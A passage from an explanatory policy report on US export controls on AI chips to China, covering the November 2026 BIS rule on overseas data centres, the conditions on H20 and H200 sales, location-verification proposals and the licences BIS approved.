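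The Chilean company can't avoid the limit just by putting the extra 300 chips in a second building. BIS counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It counts truly separate sites separately, and the law firm advises operators to consider whether to split off the computing power that serves Chinese customers. The limit is easier to avoid for running finished models than for training large ones. Each site can answer its own share of users' requests, but chips training a large model have to work together, so splitting them up defeats much of the purpose.

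Another way around the limit is the exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS says they do not pose the same threat. But the same H200s that rank videos can also train a language model, so to rely on the exception safely, a data centre has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is. Many cloud customers would refuse to let a provider inspect their work, so the provider may have little more than a signed promise.

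BIS will review licence applications case by case. In January 2026 it kept a presumption of denial for selling chips to Chinese companies outside China, so a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore may find it easier to get permission to rent H200s than to buy them. That makes some sense, because cutting off a rental customer is easier than taking back a chip that has been sold. Case-by-case review also gives officials a lot of discretion, and Trump's remark about Lutnick suggests that relations with Beijing could influence how they use it.

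### How the checks compare with the 2024 cloud proposal

Both measures deal with renting, but they cover different companies.

| | 2024 cloud proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip exporters, foreign foundries and overseas data centres |
| Which customers trigger duties | Every foreign customer, even on a free trial | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, above 12,000,000 TPP |
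| What the checks must establish | Identity, address, means of payment, IP addresses | Ownership and control, amount of computing power, type of use |
| What the government gets | Annual certifications and reports on some large training runs | Licence applications |
| Binding | No | Yes, since November 19, 2026 |

The 2024 proposal grew out of concern about hackers, who may need only one rented server. A server with eight H200s has about 1 percent of the computing power that triggers the new rule, so the rule does not apply to hackers who rent only one. Most small customers also avoid the questions that made the 2024 proposal unpopular.

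The 2026 checks go deeper into ownership. According to BIS, companies must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. A minority Chinese stake would not normally make a customer Chinese under the headquarters test, but the data centre is still supposed to identify it. The rule also gives more weight to one of the May 2025 red flags. Previously, if a cloud company could not confirm that its users were headquartered outside China, the seller had a warning sign about business that was often legal. Now the sale may need a licence.

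The rule leaves a large gap inside the United States. BIS describes it as a control on "overseas data centers", and a sale between two American companies for use in Virginia is not an export. A Chinese company that now needs a licence to rent 5,000 H200s in Malaysia could apparently still rent them in Virginia without one, unless the provider knows of a military or weapons use. Yet BIS justifies the rule mainly by what Chinese companies could do with the computing power, which doesn't depend on where the servers are. The government could reply that nobody will smuggle servers out of Virginia unnoticed and that American courts can reach the operator. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the Virginia provider to identify its customer. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the new rule as narrowing the old position on cloud computing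 without entirely overturning it.

### Five countries and the foundries

The second part of the rule requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion. The five countries were among about 120 that faced caps under the Framework. Exports to the rest now need a licence only if the country was already on the older lists or if there is a problem with the buyer or its customers.

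Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five. The Megaspeed investigation helps explain the choice of Singapore and Malaysia, but it doesn't justify including Brazil. Even if the list is right today, smugglers can move to a sixth country faster than BIS can write a rule. The power to add countries helps only after someone notices that the trade has moved.

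The third part tightens the foundry rule. When a chip's designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement, foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that the chip is not a restricted AI chip. Singapore has just become such a country, so designers there will find it harder to get chips made than they did in 2025. South Korea's *Electronic Times* (2026) reports that BIS has sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. The newspaper expects the change to hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies, which used that route to handle third-country orders quickly.

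### Enforcement and existing contracts

Bureaucracy Times also asks whether the government might do better to enforce its existing licence requirements than to add more. The administration points to its enforcement record. The Departments of Commerce and Justice count 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, and an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. The penalties figure covers all export control cases, so it doesn't measure how well BIS polices AI chips. The Megaspeed case reflects less well on enforcement, because Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and the first site inspection in the official timeline came in June 2025. The new rule will be harder for BIS to enforce, because an inspector can count servers in an afternoon but needs contracts, ownership records and usage logs to learn who is renting them.

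Existing services face the first deadline. A data centre operator that was already providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The operator must have the licence by then, so one with a complete application could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. The public comment period closes on January 19, which leaves BIS four weeks to change the terms before they take effect for these operators.

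Operators also have reason to worry about their past business. In the rule, BIS makes several statements about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "contestable", and operators can point to BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing. A company that relied on those opinions when it signed a five-year contract must now ask BIS for permission to finish it, and in its application it will tell BIS which Chinese customers it has been serving.

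## What checks come with H20 and H200 sales to China, and do they include chip location?

The Trump administration let some Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H20 and then its H200 directly, while BIS was working out how to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. The government published no customer checks for the H20. It published a long list for the H200, but the Chinese buyer does the most important check, on who uses the chips. No published condition for either chip requires anyone to verify its location.

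### The H20 reversal

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told it by letter that it needed one. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

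In July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences after all. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China, down from the 20 percent he had asked for.

These announcements left open what a buyer had to disclose, whether it could rent the chips to others, and how anyone would check compliance. The licences may have covered these points, but BIS doesn't normally publish licences. Even the revenue share wasn't based on a published regulation, and its legal basis was doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

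### What the AI Action Plan proposed

Location verification became part of the administration's policy in July 2025, the same month as the H20 reversal. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that the government work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute" to ensure that chips are not in countries of concern. This wording creates no duty for anyone, and the plan cannot bind companies because it only makes recommendations.

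Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who had published an early report on the technique, found the cautious wording understandable. They suggested that "exploring" could already mean working with Nvidia to test the technique on its chips in high-risk countries.

In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no farther away than the speed of light multiplied by half the round-trip time.

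Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away (300 × 10 ÷ 2). The nearest part of China's Hainan island is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so the real distance is even shorter.

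A slow answer proves much less, because a reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a building across the street with a congested network. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't answer, and if someone extracts its secret key, a different machine can answer in its place. An inspector would still have good reason to start with the chips that had stopped answering.

The technique also cannot show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents servers in Malaysia, as Megaspeed's customers allegedly did, every chip will pass the location check.

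This kind of location check is even less useful for chips that BIS has licensed for China. If a chip answered a server in Hong Kong within 10 milliseconds, it would be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, an area that includes Shanghai, Wuhan and much of the rest of China's data-centre industry. Somebody would have to run trusted servers close to each Chinese data centre to tell them apart, and Beijing would have to allow it.

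### Nvidia's change of position

China reacted to proposals for tracking features in AI chips before any became mandatory. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for such features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

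Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that August against building kill switches and backdoors into chips. He said hackers will eventually find a way to exploit any permanent control that the owner can't turn off, but that optional software under the owner's control is acceptable. His argument is persuasive against a remote off switch but weaker against a feature that only answers a timing signal, because an attacker who broke that feature could learn or fake a chip's location but not shut down a data centre.

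In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software of the kind Reber had defended. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still opposed a legal mandate in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that the company could comply with one. Foster said they never put this in writing. He is a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. In November 2026 Congress was considering the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

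On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They must use it to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The system covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia's stated aim is to combat "possible smuggling and diversion", as quoted in Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

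Nvidia imposed this requirement itself, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate about export controls. BIS can use the results but has not legally required the tool. The requirement probably does not apply to the large Chinese companies with H200 licences, because Alibaba and Tencent are not neoclouds in the usual sense.

### The January 2026 rule

Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent. BIS had been reviewing applications to export such chips to China under a presumption of denial. Under a final rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, it now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the exporter supplies a set of certifications.

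The limits fit the chips BIS had in mind. The H200 has a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, at roughly 36,000 and 8,000.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still presumes it will deny applications to ship the chips directly from there to China. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where an American laboratory tests them. This route also lets the government collect its share as a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they enter the country, which avoids the constitutional problem with taxing exports.

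Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. Exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. The rule's introduction applies this cap to shipments of the product, while the regulation counts total processing performance (TPP). The two measures give the same result for a single model such as the H200, because every unit has the same TPP. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China.

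The other conditions concern the chip and its users:

| Condition | Who does the checking | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| The chip performs as described | An independent US laboratory, on a sample it chooses | The laboratory's certification |
| No military or other barred party buys or uses the chips | The exporter for the sale, the Chinese buyer for remote users | The exporter's certification |
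| The buyer screens remote users | The Chinese buyer | A description of its procedures |
| Remote users in or from China and seven other places are known | The Chinese buyer, or another party that knows them | A list, supplied through the exporter |
| The chips are physically secure | The Chinese buyer | A description, supplied by the exporter |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. BIS's press release says the tests verify the product's "performance and security", but the regulation lists only technical specifications such as processing power, memory and the speed of connections to other chips. A laboratory can confirm that a shipment contains H200s rather than faster chips, but it has no role after the shipment leaves the country.

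The regulation contains no location requirement. The exporter doesn't have to install tracking software, inspect the data centre or report later on where the chips are. BIS says it will routinely confirm parts of the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", and it could add a location condition to an individual licence. But inspecting a site in China depends on the Chinese government's cooperation.

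### The buyer checks and the exporter vouches

BIS says in the rule's introduction that the Chinese buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures. The regulation requires the exporter to obtain a description of those procedures and pass it to BIS. It does not specify which identity documents the buyer must collect, how far it must trace ownership or how long it must keep records. The 2024 cloud proposal was far more specific about what an American provider would have to ask a foreign customer taking a free trial.

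The list of remote users covers those located, headquartered or with an ultimate parent in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, this includes nearly every customer. The exporter supplies the list with the application, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it, although cloud customers change daily. The AI Diffusion Framework would have required validated companies to update their lists every six months.

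The buyer must also accept limits on sharing models trained on the chips, including its customers' models. It may not transfer the models' weights to a user not named in the licence without BIS's approval, or give a barred party remote access to the models.

Suppose a Chinese cloud company buys 5,000 H200s and later rents 200 of them to a university laboratory that works for the Chinese military. The rule forbids this if the laboratory counts as a military end user. A location check would not detect the rental, because all 5,000 chips would still be where they were supposed to be. Only the cloud company could notice, and if it acted, it would lose a customer and perhaps the goodwill of its own government. The exporter certified the arrangement based on a document the cloud company wrote, and would be hard to punish if it had no reason to doubt that document.

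BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. Such estimates are partly a formality, but 17 minutes is a short time in which to describe how a company the size of Tencent screens its cloud customers.

### The licence negotiations

About a week after the rule took effect, the government said it would approve sales to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Freifeld (2026), in *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump*, reported on February 4 that Nvidia had not accepted some conditions, including the KYC requirement as drafted. Nvidia replied that, as an intermediary, it could not accept or reject conditions on its own because its customers would have to comply with them. It said KYC was "not the issue" but the terms had to be "commercially practical".

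Nvidia had a point, because a seller can't guarantee what a foreign cloud company will do inside its own data centres. But the rule depends on the seller's certification. If Nvidia is only an intermediary, it is disclaiming responsibility for the most important check, even though it is the only company in the arrangement that American courts can easily reach.

Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies by May and deliveries followed, so the two sides reached some agreement. Neither appears to have published the final KYC terms, so it is unclear which side gave way. Nvidia later said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

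### What BIS approved

Much of what is known about the licences comes from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) puts the exact total at 879,868. That is about a quarter of the number requested and more than 17 times the basic cap the Framework would have set for a whole country.

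Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31 percent of the total, and all are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after BIS had cleared their licences. The Pentagon's list doesn't by itself prohibit exports, and the January rule uses the EAR's separate definition of a military end user. Still, a seller could hardly avoid treating a customer's presence on the list as a red flag.

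Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to the committee. Some of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, which Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called suspected "smuggling fronts". A New York Times investigation had found empty offices and connections to sanctioned companies. Commerce cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation. The smuggling claim is unproven, but an empty office is close to what BIS told sellers to look for in May 2025, and here BIS itself had the application.

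Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the share going to companies on the Pentagon's list raises doubts about whether Commerce did any serious security review. BIS answered that several agencies take part in its decisions. Stacy Rasgon, a Bernstein analyst, thought approving one chip in four suggested a real process. The ratio is weak evidence either way, since companies that expect cuts may ask for more than they need.

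### What reached China

As of May 11, 2026, the records marked the chips "approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that the quantity delivered was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was holding up the rest. Every purchase needs approval from China's state planning agency, which wanted companies to keep most of their chips off the mainland, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips.

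Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $27,000 each, that would be roughly 89,000 chips, a tenth of what BIS had approved. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17, without explaining why, that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong that month, and Beijing had not yet let them in.

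The January rule ties each sale to a named buyer and the security measures described for that buyer, so moving those chips from Hong Kong to Shenzhen would matter even though the EAR treats Hong Kong as part of China. Diversion would be easiest from a stockpile on the border. Signal timing would do little to detect it, because a crated chip can't respond to a signal and the two cities are only about 30 kilometres apart.

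### The case for selling and the case against

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler defends the sales by saying they will strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said more bluntly that the aim of selling the H20 was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. If they write their software for Nvidia's chips, switching to Huawei's becomes harder, and Huawei loses the revenue and feedback it needs to improve. BIS also learns more from licensed sales than from smuggling, since even a poor application names a buyer.

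Critics reply that the chips add far more to China's computing power than the conditions can control. If Tencent's 150,000 chips were all H200s running at 40 percent of peak speed, they could reach the Framework's threshold of 10^26 operations in under three weeks. If Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, H200s will add to China's supply without replacing any of Huawei's output.

Beijing's behaviour makes the first case harder to believe. It understands the plan to make Chinese companies dependent on American chips, and is resisting it by rationing those chips to protect its own industry. The rationing has also kept most of the computing power that worries critics out of use. But Beijing can lift it at any time, and American officials would then rely on KYC procedures that Chinese cloud companies wrote for themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that older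 Nvidia chips going to China need no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).
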